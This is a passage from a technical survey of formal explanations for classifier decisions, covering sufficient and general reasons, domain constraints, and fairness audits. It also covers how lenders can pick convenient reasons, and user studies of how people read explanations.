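**The widest region may not count as an inflated explanation.** The definition allows ranges only for the features in a sufficient reason. In the x + y classifier, when x is 10 and y is 8, x alone guarantees the yes, so {x} is the only reason. With y free, x can't go below 10, so the only inflated explanation is "x is exactly 10". The region "x at least 5, y at least 5" also covers this instance and guarantees the yes for a quarter of all inputs, but the definition excludes it because {x, y} is not a sufficient reason. Dropping a feature can therefore reduce coverage overall.

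The same example contradicts a remark in the 2023 paper. Izza and colleagues suggest that the program could start from all the features instead of a reason, and drop every feature whose range grows to include all its values. They state that the remaining features would form a sufficient reason. But if the program starts with x, it lowers x to 2 while y is fixed at 8, and then can't lower y at all. Neither range includes all the values, so both features remain, although the reason contains only x.

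Coverage can do more than break ties. Cooper and Amgoud use it to discard some reasons when the features constrain each other.

### Keeping all the ranges in one formula

The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or", which removes the need to choose between them. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, define the general reason, a counterpart for features with more than two values.

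In their example, a classifier judges Susan to be susceptible to a disease. She is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A sufficient reason for the decision is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A. But the classifier would make the same decision if she had type B, so a more general explanation is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A or B. The complete reason can't include this explanation, because it can contain only the exact values in the instance. The general reason can contain any set of values that includes the instance's value. It is the weakest such formula that guarantees the decision, and if all features are yes/no, it is the same as the complete reason.

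Ji and Darwiche also give a test for whether an input satisfies the general reason. The input must have the same class as the instance, and it must keep that class when we change any of its features to the instance's values. For "x + y is at least 10" and the instance (8, 8), an input passes the test if x + y, x + 8 and 8 + y are all at least 10. The general reason is therefore

x + y is at least 10, x is at least 2, and y is at least 2.

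With whole numbers, this covers 60 of the 121 inputs, compared with 36 for the widest pair of ranges. It is also unique and doesn't depend on the order of the features or on how we measure size.

The general reason also keeps the regions that inflated explanations leave out. The classifier in the earlier example outputs yes if a person is at most 30, or is at most 40 and has a low income. For a 25-year-old with a low income, the only reason over columns is age, which widens to "at most 30". The general reason is "at most 30, or at most 40 with a low income", which is the classifier's whole rule.

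Reporting sets of values also improves contrastive explanations. One contrastive explanation for Susan's result consists of her weight and her blood type. There are six ways to change both, and the explanation guarantees only that at least one of them changes the decision. For example, changing them to normal weight and type O changes the decision, but changing them to underweight and type AB doesn't. Ji and Darwiche's general version lists "overweight" and "type A, B or AB". The decision is certain to change if both values move outside these sets, so that Susan has type O blood and is either normal weight or underweight.

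The general reason, like the complete reason, is a formula rather than a list, and it can be just as hard to read. Ji and Darwiche also define general sufficient reasons, which are simple lists of features with their sets of values, like the one about Susan's age and blood type. These are among the prime implicants of the general reason, which are the widest such lists that guarantee it. The instance (8, 8) with whole numbers has seven general sufficient reasons, one for each t from 2 to 8, so anyone who wants a list of ranges still has to choose one.

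## Whether correlated features add reasons or remove them

If a table has separate columns for sex and pregnancy, a sufficiency check also covers rows that are both male and pregnant. Some researchers think that checking such impossible combinations makes reasons needlessly long, and that correlated features produce unnecessary reasons. Others want a guarantee that holds for the whole input space, including these combinations.

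### Two kinds of redundancy

Two signals can be redundant because the classifier accepts either one, or because they always occur together in the world. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, perhaps because two columns record the same test result, and that both are on. The next table shows the sufficient reasons for a yes from each of four classifiers.

| Classifier | Checking every combination | Checking only inputs with x₁ = x₂ |
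|---|---|---|
| x₁ | {x₁} | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| x₂ | {x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| x₁ or x₂ | {x₁}, {x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| x₁ and x₂ | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |

Under the standard definition, which checks every combination, only the classifier that accepts either signal has two reasons. The correlation doesn't affect this count. If we check only inputs that can occur, all four classifiers have the same two reasons, because they give the same output on every such input.

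Correlation can still raise the standard count by affecting which features a model learns to use. If three columns always agree, a decision tree needs only one of them, so a yes decision has one sufficient reason. A random forest of three trees might use a different column in each tree. Any two columns then guarantee the majority vote, which gives three sufficient reasons. The same may happen with neighbouring pixels in pictures of digits.

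### The case for leaving out impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, start from a known constraint, such as "only women can be pregnant", and call an input possible if it satisfies the constraint. A set S of features is then sufficient if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

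A reason is a set of features that is sufficient for the decision and contains no superfluous features. In one example, doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together. The reason "drug A and not drug B" is longer than necessary, because "drug A" already rules out drug B.

Every standard reason contains at least one of these restricted reasons. A standard reason guarantees the decision for all inputs, including the possible ones, and the deletion method can then remove any features that aren't needed for the possible inputs. The smallest restricted reason is therefore never longer than the smallest standard reason.

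Gorji and Rubin also show that their definition is the standard one applied to a modified classifier, which gives every impossible input the same output as the instance. Impossible inputs then can't rule out a reason, so the deletion method, the hitting-set rule and the searches for all reasons still work.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give an example with a small income classifier that tries three rules in order:

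1. A married person has a high income.
2. Otherwise, a man who is not a husband has a low income.
3. Otherwise, the person has a high income.

The classifier outputs low for a separated man listed as "not in family", and the only standard sufficient reason is {status, relationship, sex}. The reason has to include his status because the first rule would apply to a married man who is not in a family. In the data, men who are not in a family are always separated, so {relationship, sex} is enough if we ignore combinations that never occur there.

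Impossible inputs are a bigger problem for contrastive explanations. {status} is one under the standard definition, because the man's predicted income would be high if he were married and still not in a family. He could not act on this. Yu and colleagues give {status, relationship} as the corrected version. This correction also requires the rule that every husband is married, because otherwise changing his relationship to "husband" while leaving him separated would be enough to change the prediction. With both rules in force, the decision has two reasons, {sex, relationship} and {sex, status}, so the constraints have shortened the original reason and added a second one.

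The classifiers designed to fool LIME and SHAP use race only when an input looks real. If only inputs that look real count as possible, race alone is a sufficient reason for the decision. A standard sufficient reason, which must hold for all inputs, may also have to include whatever makes the input look real.

### The case for checking everything

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* bases the correctness of a reason on the standard guarantee, which covers every input that meets the reason's conditions. This guarantee doesn't depend on beliefs about which inputs occur, so a wrong belief can't invalidate it. Combinations of feature values that never occurred in the past can appear through a typing error, a change in the population or a deliberate attack. If the classifier is "x₁" and the x₁ and x₂ columns have always matched, the reason {x₁} is still correct when they first differ, but {x₂} is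 not.

The other argument is that standard reasons show what the classifier uses. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which explains classifiers of nodes in a graph, holds that minimality identifies the inputs a model actually relies on. When a decision has several reasons, one of them doesn't identify all those inputs, but a standard reason never includes a feature that the classifier ignores, while a restricted reason can. Suppose an audit covers a town where low income (x₁) and membership of an ethnic group (x₂) always coincide. The restricted definition gives the same reasons whether the classifier uses income or ethnicity.

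Gorji and Rubin accept this consequence. They require that two classifiers have the same reasons if they agree on all possible inputs, even if they disagree on impossible ones. Any definition that meets this requirement gives the two classifiers in the town the same reasons.

The standard definition, which leaves out constraints, is still the usual choice. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adopts it and lists constraints among the extensions. In the software package PyXAI, constraints are off unless the user turns them on, according to the documentation page *Theories*. *FAME* (2026), a method for neural networks, guarantees the output over a given domain of inputs.

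### How leaving out inputs adds reasons

When correlations between features rule out some inputs, there are fewer inputs to check, so a set of features can more easily be sufficient. This can create new reasons. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier outputs yes if f₁ is off, and f₂ is on whenever f₁ is on. In the instance, both are off. The only standard reason, which ignores the constraint between the features, is {f₁}. But f₂ can be off only if f₁ is off, so {f₂} is also a reason once the constraint is taken into account.

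In an example from Yu and colleagues, a constraint on the features raises the number of reasons from one to three. The classifier outputs yes if at least two of a, b and c are on, and the constraint is that a and b are always on when c is off. In the instance being explained, a and b are on and c is off. The only standard reason, which ignores the constraint, is {a, b}. Under the constraint, {c} is a reason because c being off forces a and b to be on. {a} is also a reason, because if a is on, then either c or b must be on too. The same argument makes {b} a reason. Yu and colleagues use this example to show that a reason under a constraint need not be part of any standard reason.

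Constraints can also merge reasons. Gorji and Rubin describe a company that shortlists graduates by the courses they took. A graduate who took all four courses has two standard reasons, {logic, knowledge representation} and {probability, knowledge representation}. The university requires everyone to take logic or probability and sets some prerequisites. These rules reduce both reasons to {knowledge representation}.

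The increase can be enormous. In Cooper and Amgoud's largest example, the classifier looks only at the last of n features, and the constraint is that this feature is on exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are on. All n features are on in the instance. The standard definition gives one reason, {fₙ}. Under the constraint, any ⌊n/2⌋ of the other n − 1 features force fₙ to be on, so each such set is also a reason. The total is

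C(n − 1, ⌊n/2⌋) + 1,

which is 184,757 for n = 21. The paper prints C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), which would be 352,716, but the sets are chosen from only n − 1 features.

A classifier that ignores f₂₁ and counts the other 20 features directly, with a threshold of 10, agrees with Cooper and Amgoud's classifier on every possible input.

| Classifier | Standard reasons | Reasons over possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
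| Looks only at f₂₁ | 1 | 184,757 |
| Counts the other 20 features | 184,756 | 184,757 |

The standard counts reflect how each classifier works, and the restricted counts reflect only how the features are related.

### Keeping the reasons with the widest coverage

Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding a reason if another one applies to all the same possible inputs and to others as well. The previous section used the size of a reason's coverage to choose among ranges. Cooper and Amgoud's rule considers only whether one coverage contains another, so it doesn't depend on any scale.

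In the example with f₁ and f₂, {f₁} covers every possible input with f₁ off, and {f₂} covers only one of them, so {f₁} remains. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {pregnant} is removed, leaving {woman}. For the classifier that looks only at f₂₁, all 184,756 extra reasons disappear.

Reasons with the same coverage can't eliminate each other, so Cooper and Amgoud's strictest version keeps one from each such group. The next table shows the effect on the 21-feature example with all features on, under two constraints an office might have.

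| What is possible | Reasons over possible inputs | After comparing coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| The two documents for a requirement always come together | 1,025 | 2 |
| The director signs exactly the complete applications | 1,025 | 1 |

With the second constraint, all 1,024 reasons made of documents cover the same applications, those with all twenty documents, so only one of them remains, along with {z}. With the third, {z} covers every approved application, so it eliminates all the others. In both cases, comparing coverage removes the reasons, and the restriction by itself removes none.

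This strongly supports the view that much of the surplus comes from how we describe the inputs. But the remaining reason may be a feature that the classifier doesn't use. The classifier that counts 20 features also ends up with {f₂₁} as its only reason, although f₂₁ is not one of the features it counts. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the classifier is "x₁", the choice between {x₁} and {x₂} is arbitrary.

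Gorji and Rubin considered a similar rule and rejected it because it can eliminate shorter reasons. A reason with few features can cover fewer possible inputs than a longer one, and they see no basis for preferring either without assuming more about what people want.

The rule also makes reasons much harder to find. To confirm that a sufficient set has the widest coverage, a program has to rule out every rival set, which may mean searching for an input that matches the rival but gets a different class. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, the same complexity as finding a smallest reason in a random forest. Their method starts with all the features of the instance, looks for a sufficient set with strictly wider coverage, switches to it and repeats. It needs at most n rounds, because each new set forces fewer of the instance's values.

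*Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) shows that finding one reason for a decision tree, which is fast under the standard definition, becomes NP-hard under an arbitrary constraint, even without comparing coverage. It stays fast for simple constraints, such as "an income of at least 40 is also at least 30". The paper still calls it mandatory to take constraints into account, because explanations could otherwise be meaningless.

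### What the experiments measured

Evidence about the number of reasons comes from two decisions. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, an earlier version of their paper, Gorji and Rubin (2021) trained a decision tree on data from 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict who would recover well. They turned each column with several categories into yes/no features, one per category, with the constraint that exactly one feature per column is on.

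One patient's favourable prediction had a single standard reason: not in age band 6, not in age band 7, motor category 5 and pupil category 1. Under the constraint it had eight, probably because each of the three columns can be expressed in two ways, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 reasons. For example, "pupil category 1" can also be written as "in neither of the other two pupil categories". The eight reasons fall into two groups, with equal coverage within each group. One group includes a reason with only three features, which names the patient's own age band. The other includes the original reason and covers more patients. If each column were one feature, the decision would have one reason, made up of age, motor category and pupils.

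The other decision came from a tree that judges whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. The decision had 8 standard reasons, 11 under the constraint that no square holds both an X and an O, and 46 when the constraint also required the players to take turns. One of the 46 includes three blank squares and an O in a corner, but none of the three squares with which X won. These two decisions were selected, so they can't show what is typical, but they do show that constraints can increase the number of reasons in trained classifiers.

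Yu and colleagues measured length on a much larger scale. They mined if-then rules from 62 versions of 24 datasets, keeping only those that had no exceptions in the training data. They compared reasons with and without these rules for decision lists, boosted trees and neural networks with binary weights. The table shows the average length of a smallest reason before and after they applied the rules.

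| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

Contrastive explanations became longer. For the boosted trees on Adult, the average length of the smallest one rose from 1.10 to 2.13 features, which means many of the single-feature changes that seemed to flip a decision relied on hypothetical people who don't fit the rules. Yu and colleagues listed at most the 20 smallest explanations per instance, so their results don't show whether the total number of reasons rose or fell.

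The same rules also changed the results for other explanation methods. Yu and colleagues tested whether the features that SHAP identifies as supporting a decision are enough to guarantee it. Depending on the type of model, between 49% and 73% of these feature sets guaranteed the decision when every combination of feature values was allowed, and between 92% and 95% did so under the rules. Much of SHAP's apparent failure therefore came from inputs that the rules exclude.

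All these gains depend on the rules being true. The rules were about 99% accurate on held-out data, but each dataset had about 2,100 of them on average. By these averages, a new input breaks about 20 rules, although most of the violations may fall on a few unusual people. When an input breaks a rule, the definition wrongly counts the features that break it as sufficient for any decision, because no input allowed by the rules has them. Yu and colleagues' theorems exclude this case by assuming that the instance obeys the rules.

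After finding a reason, the program drops the rules one at a time and keeps only those the reason needs to be sufficient. This is a partial safeguard, because a person can then read the reason and its assumptions together, as in "male and not in a family, given that such men are separated", and reject the reason if an assumption is false.

### Replacing the input space with data

Cooper and Amgoud also consider checking only the rows of a dataset. A set of features is then sufficient if every row that matches the instance on those features has the same class as the instance. This works for any classifier we can run, even if we don't know its inner workings. With m rows and n features, one check takes time proportional to m × n, and finding a reason with the widest coverage takes time at most proportional to m² × n².

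The guarantee now covers only those rows. In one of their examples, a classifier outputs yes if f₁ and f₂ are both on or f₃ and f₄ are both on. For an instance with all four on, the standard reasons are {f₁, f₂} and {f₃, f₄}. Their six-row dataset has no row with f₁ on and f₂ off, so the first reason shrinks to {f₁}, even though the classifier outputs no when only f₁ is on.

Explanations for different inputs can then contradict each other. For example, a dataset with mice and eagles but no platypuses can support "milks its young" as a reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal, and "lays eggs" as a reason for classifying an eagle as not a mammal. A platypus meets both conditions. Standard or restricted reasons can't contradict each other this way, because an input that met both conditions would have to get both classes.

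Sparse data make the problem worse. If only one patient in a table is exactly 1.825 m tall, height alone is a sufficient reason for whatever the classifier decides about that patient. Comparing coverage removes this reason if another reason covers the patient's row and at least one other row, but it can't restore the guarantee for patients who aren't in the table.

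## What a person can conclude from each report

A report supports a conclusion only if the conclusion is true for every classifier and instance that could have produced the report. Many conclusions that seem natural to draw from a sufficient reason do not meet this condition.

### One reason

Suppose an instance has two features, both on, and a person is shown only the reason {1} for a yes. They can conclude that the output stays yes as long as feature 1 stays on, whatever the value of feature 2.

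Both "x₁" and "x₁ or x₂" could have produced this reason. Two further conclusions are true for the first classifier and false for the second:

- "Feature 2 played no part." For "x₁ or x₂", feature 2 also guarantees the yes by itself.
- "Switching feature 1 off would change the output." For "x₁ or x₂", the output would still be yes because feature 2 is on.

A weaker version of the second conclusion is always true. A reason without one of its features is no longer sufficient, so changing that feature, perhaps together with features outside the reason, can change the decision. For example, with "x₁ or x₂", switching off feature 1 changes the output only if feature 2 is switched off too.

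If the person also knows that {1} is a smallest reason, they can conclude that no shorter reason exists. They could still make either mistake, because {1} and {2} are both smallest reasons for "x₁ or x₂".

### The other reports

The next table shows what several reports contain for three classifiers when both features are on.

| Report | x₁ | x₁ or x₂ | x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reason | {1} | {1} or {2} | {1, 2} |
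| Necessary features | 1 | none | 1 and 2 |
| Irrelevant features | 2 | none | none |
| Frequency of 1 and of 2 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| Contrastive explanations | {1} | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} |

Except for the single reason, every report that covers both necessary and irrelevant features distinguishes the three classifiers. People can still read too much into each of these reports.

Changing one necessary yes/no feature always changes the decision, but changing two may not. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs yes if z is on and x and y are either both on or both off. When all three are on, the only reason is {x, y, z}, so every feature is necessary. Switching off x changes the output to no, but switching off both x and y leaves it at yes, for a new reason. So even a person who knows all the reasons for a decision can't conclude that someone to whom none of them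 applies would get a different decision.

A person who knows all the sufficient reasons can make "even if" statements. Susan, the applicant with high grades who passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, would have been admitted even if her grades had not been high, because of the exam and her hometown. Darwiche and Hirth allow such a statement if the features after "because" are the only sufficient reason for the decision after the change.

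A frequency between 0 and 1 doesn't show whether a feature is sufficient alone. When both features of "x₁ or x₂" are on, each has a frequency of 1/2 and is sufficient alone. When all four features are on for a classifier that needs at least two of them, each also has a frequency of 1/2, but none is sufficient alone.

A contrastive explanation supports a conclusion about change only if all the other features stay the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a borrower who is told to raise her income and reduce her debt. She isn't told that the model also uses her length of employment, so she moves to a better-paid job and may be rejected again because she has just started there. The full list of contrastive explanations avoids this problem, because a change can overturn the decision only if it alters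 every feature in at least one of them.

Ranges guarantee the decision inside their limits but don't show what happens outside them. For the classifier "x + y is at least 10" and the instance (8, 8), one inflated explanation is "x at least 2, y at least 8". Changing y to 7 puts it outside its range, but the output is still yes because 8 + 7 = 15.

### Whether a decision depends on a sensitive feature

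Darwiche and Hirth call a feature protected if a classifier should not use it for a decision, such as sex or ethnicity. A decision is biased, in their sense, if changing only protected features can change it, and a classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. They prove two results:

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.
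- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions contains a protected feature.

One sufficient reason without protected features proves that the decision is unbiased, although the classifier may still be biased. If a reason includes a protected feature, the classifier is biased, but the decision may not be.

Their example is a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so her two reasons are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. The first proves that her admission is not biased. The second proves that the classifier is biased, since it would admit a woman with good grades who failed the exam only if she came from a rich hometown.

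Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. The sufficient reasons for his admission are {grades, male} and {grades, hometown}. Neither protected feature (gender or hometown) is necessary, so an auditor who changes one at a time finds no effect. But his admission is biased, because he would be rejected if both were different. The auditor can detect this with one sufficiency check that fixes all the unprotected features and lets all the protected ones vary together.

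### Choosing a convenient reason

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan if the applicant has been in their job for less than a year or lives in a certain district, and the district is a close proxy for ethnicity. An applicant meets both conditions, so the refusal has two sufficient reasons, {short employment} and {district}.

The lender uses the deletion method and always tries to drop the district first. Short employment guarantees the refusal by itself, so the method drops the district and must then keep short employment. Every applicant who meets both conditions gets the reason {short employment}, which is true, has no superfluous features and is a smallest reason. By Darwiche and Hirth's first result, it also proves that this refusal is not biased, since the applicant would have been refused in any district. But if the applicant waits a year and applies again, the model refuses them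 again, this time only because of the district.

The lender can't hide the district from applicants who meet only that condition, because every reason then includes it. The method also wouldn't hide the district if the model approved loans on either of two signals, because refused applicants would lack both and the only reason for each refusal would include both.

A relevance query on the district exposes the lender's choice. The set {district} guarantees the refusal and the empty set doesn't, so the district is relevant and the model is biased. Asking for a second reason may not expose the choice, because if high debt is a third condition that leads to refusal by itself, the second reason could be {high debt}. If z in the 21-feature example were the sensitive feature, the lender could give 1,024 different reasons without mentioning it. Reporting frequencies would not help much either, because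 z would have the lowest score.

An auditor can't replace the relevance query with a run of the deletion method that tries to drop the district last, because that run can miss a reason that includes the district. Suppose the model refuses applicants who have high debt, and also applicants who have short employment and live in the district. An applicant meets all three conditions. The method first drops short employment, because high debt is sufficient. It then keeps high debt, because the district alone is not sufficient, and finally drops the district. The result is {high debt}, although {short employment, district} is also a reason.

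*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that for any relevant feature, one can give a person a sufficient reason that contains it. A critic of the lender could therefore show {district} as the reason for a refusal that would have happened anyway. Whoever picks the reason can include or leave out any one optional feature, and a typical decision in the bank marketing data has more than 240 of those.

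### How researchers see this risk

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative situation, while a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it is in an adversarial one. There, the bank has an incentive to pick whichever explanation is hardest to contest. They argue that outsiders can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that testing the decisions directly is often better. Their paper is about LIME, SHAP and similar methods. A sufficient reason is harder to fake than those explanations because a solver can check its guarantee, but the lender's reason passes that check.

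Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, focus on explanations that are technically correct but chosen to suit the provider. They list three ways to get one: switch to another explanation method, change a method's settings, or rerun a method whose results vary until it gives a suitable one. The lender's order of features is one such setting. They say providers may do this to avoid liability, promote their own beliefs or increase profits.

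They also show how much choice a provider can have. For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, they compared programs that look for changes that would reverse the refusal. One changed only the applicant's other investments, another only the bank account, and a third all 14 features, including sex. These explanations describe how to get a different decision, so they are closer to contrastive explanations than to sufficient reasons, but the provider has the same freedom to choose.

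*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that such choices can subtly discourage people from contesting a decision, especially when the explanation is meant to build trust. It suggests explanations that let the person question the decision through dialogue.

### What US credit law requires

Barocas and colleagues connect this freedom to a legal duty. Under Regulation B, a US rule on credit, lenders that refuse an application must disclose the actual reasons, including every principal reason. Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the law didn't clearly define a principal reason.

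If every feature that guarantees the refusal by itself is a principal reason, a lender that mentions only short employment breaks the rule. But the official interpretation suggests two methods that pick the features on which the applicant scored furthest below average, regardless of whether those features guarantee the refusal. One method uses the average of applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Under either method, whether the district appears in the notice depends on how many points the model deducts for it.

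Listing every sufficient reason would be impractical for many decisions, since these notices usually give no more than four reasons. Barocas and colleagues also note that giving people more and more explanations eventually reveals the model, which businesses want to keep secret. In the 21-feature example with every feature on, the complete reason is the classifier's entire rule.

### Several explanations against one heatmap

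Experiments that show people several reasons for one decision seem to be rare. Shitole, Li and colleagues ran one with a neural network that labels photographs (*One Explanation is Not Enough*, 2020). They used the masking test to find small regions that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence, so the regions don't guarantee the decision as a sufficient reason would.

The top of a structured attention graph shows at most three regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each region are smaller versions with patches removed, along with the network's confidence in each version.

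The study divided 60 engineering students into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, along with two copies of each that had different parts covered, and guessed which copy the network would more confidently put in the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. One group got the graph, and the other two got heatmaps from the methods I-GOS and Grad-CAM, which colour the picture by importance.

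On average, students got 8.6 out of 10 answers right with the graph, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 5. Students with the graph took longer, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which wasn't true of the heatmap groups. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which summarises the study, reports that the heatmaps didn't significantly change performance compared with no explanation.

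The study doesn't establish the summary's conclusion that showing all the explanations is very helpful. The graph showed at most three regions. Unlike the heatmaps, it also showed the network's confidence after parts of a region were removed, which is close to what the students were asked. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the matching parts of the graph.

Shitole and colleagues tested these extras with 40 more students. One group had the graph without the clicking, and the other had the clicking but saw only the top regions. Both scored significantly lower than the students with the full version, although the group without clicking still beat both heatmap groups. The top regions alone are the study's closest match to a plain list of reasons. No group saw only one region, so we can't tell whether three regions were better than one.

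### What people infer from "because"

In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg studied how people interpret an explanation that names one of two causes. Their experiments, which were not about classifiers, compared cases where both causes are needed with cases where either one alone is sufficient.

In one scenario, two balls each meet a barrier. One barrier lets a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Depending on the version, either both balls must get through to push a third ball through a gate, or one is enough. Both balls get through, and the third ball passes the gate. Participants learned that someone had explained this by naming one of the two balls, and had to infer whether that ball had been likely or unlikely to get through. Other participants did an equivalent task about two employees who set off a motion detector.

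When both causes were needed, the 154 participants inferred that the named cause was the unlikely or forbidden one. When either was sufficient, they tended to infer that it was the normal one, with less certainty. Their own explanations of such events followed the same pattern. They named the abnormal cause 89% of the time when both were needed and 32% when either was enough. In a second experiment, people who knew whether the named cause was normal inferred from this whether both causes had been needed.

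People may therefore read more into "refused because of short employment" than the definition of a sufficient reason supports. They might infer that short employment is the usual ground for refusal, or that the refusal also needed something else. Neither inference is justified if the lender chose that reason in order to hide the district, or if the program went through the columns from left to right. The speaker in these experiments was a person, so they didn't test whether people make the same inferences about a program. *Causal Inference from Explanation* (2024) notes that they also didn't consider explanations that name several causes, as most sufficient reasons do.

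### The missing experiment

A direct test would use a classifier with known rules, such as the lender's, and give each group of participants a different report on the same decisions. The reports would be one reason, a smallest reason, the necessary and irrelevant features, frequency scores, contrastive explanations, and the full list of reasons. Another group would get no explanation. A version with numeric features could also include a report of ranges.

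All participants would answer the same questions: whether the decision stands if a certain feature changes, which changes would overturn it, and whether the model uses the district. "Can't tell" must be an option, because it is often the correct answer for a person who has seen only one reason. Another group should get reasons chosen to hide the model's use of the district. The share of that group who conclude that the model ignores the district would measure how well the lender's trick works.
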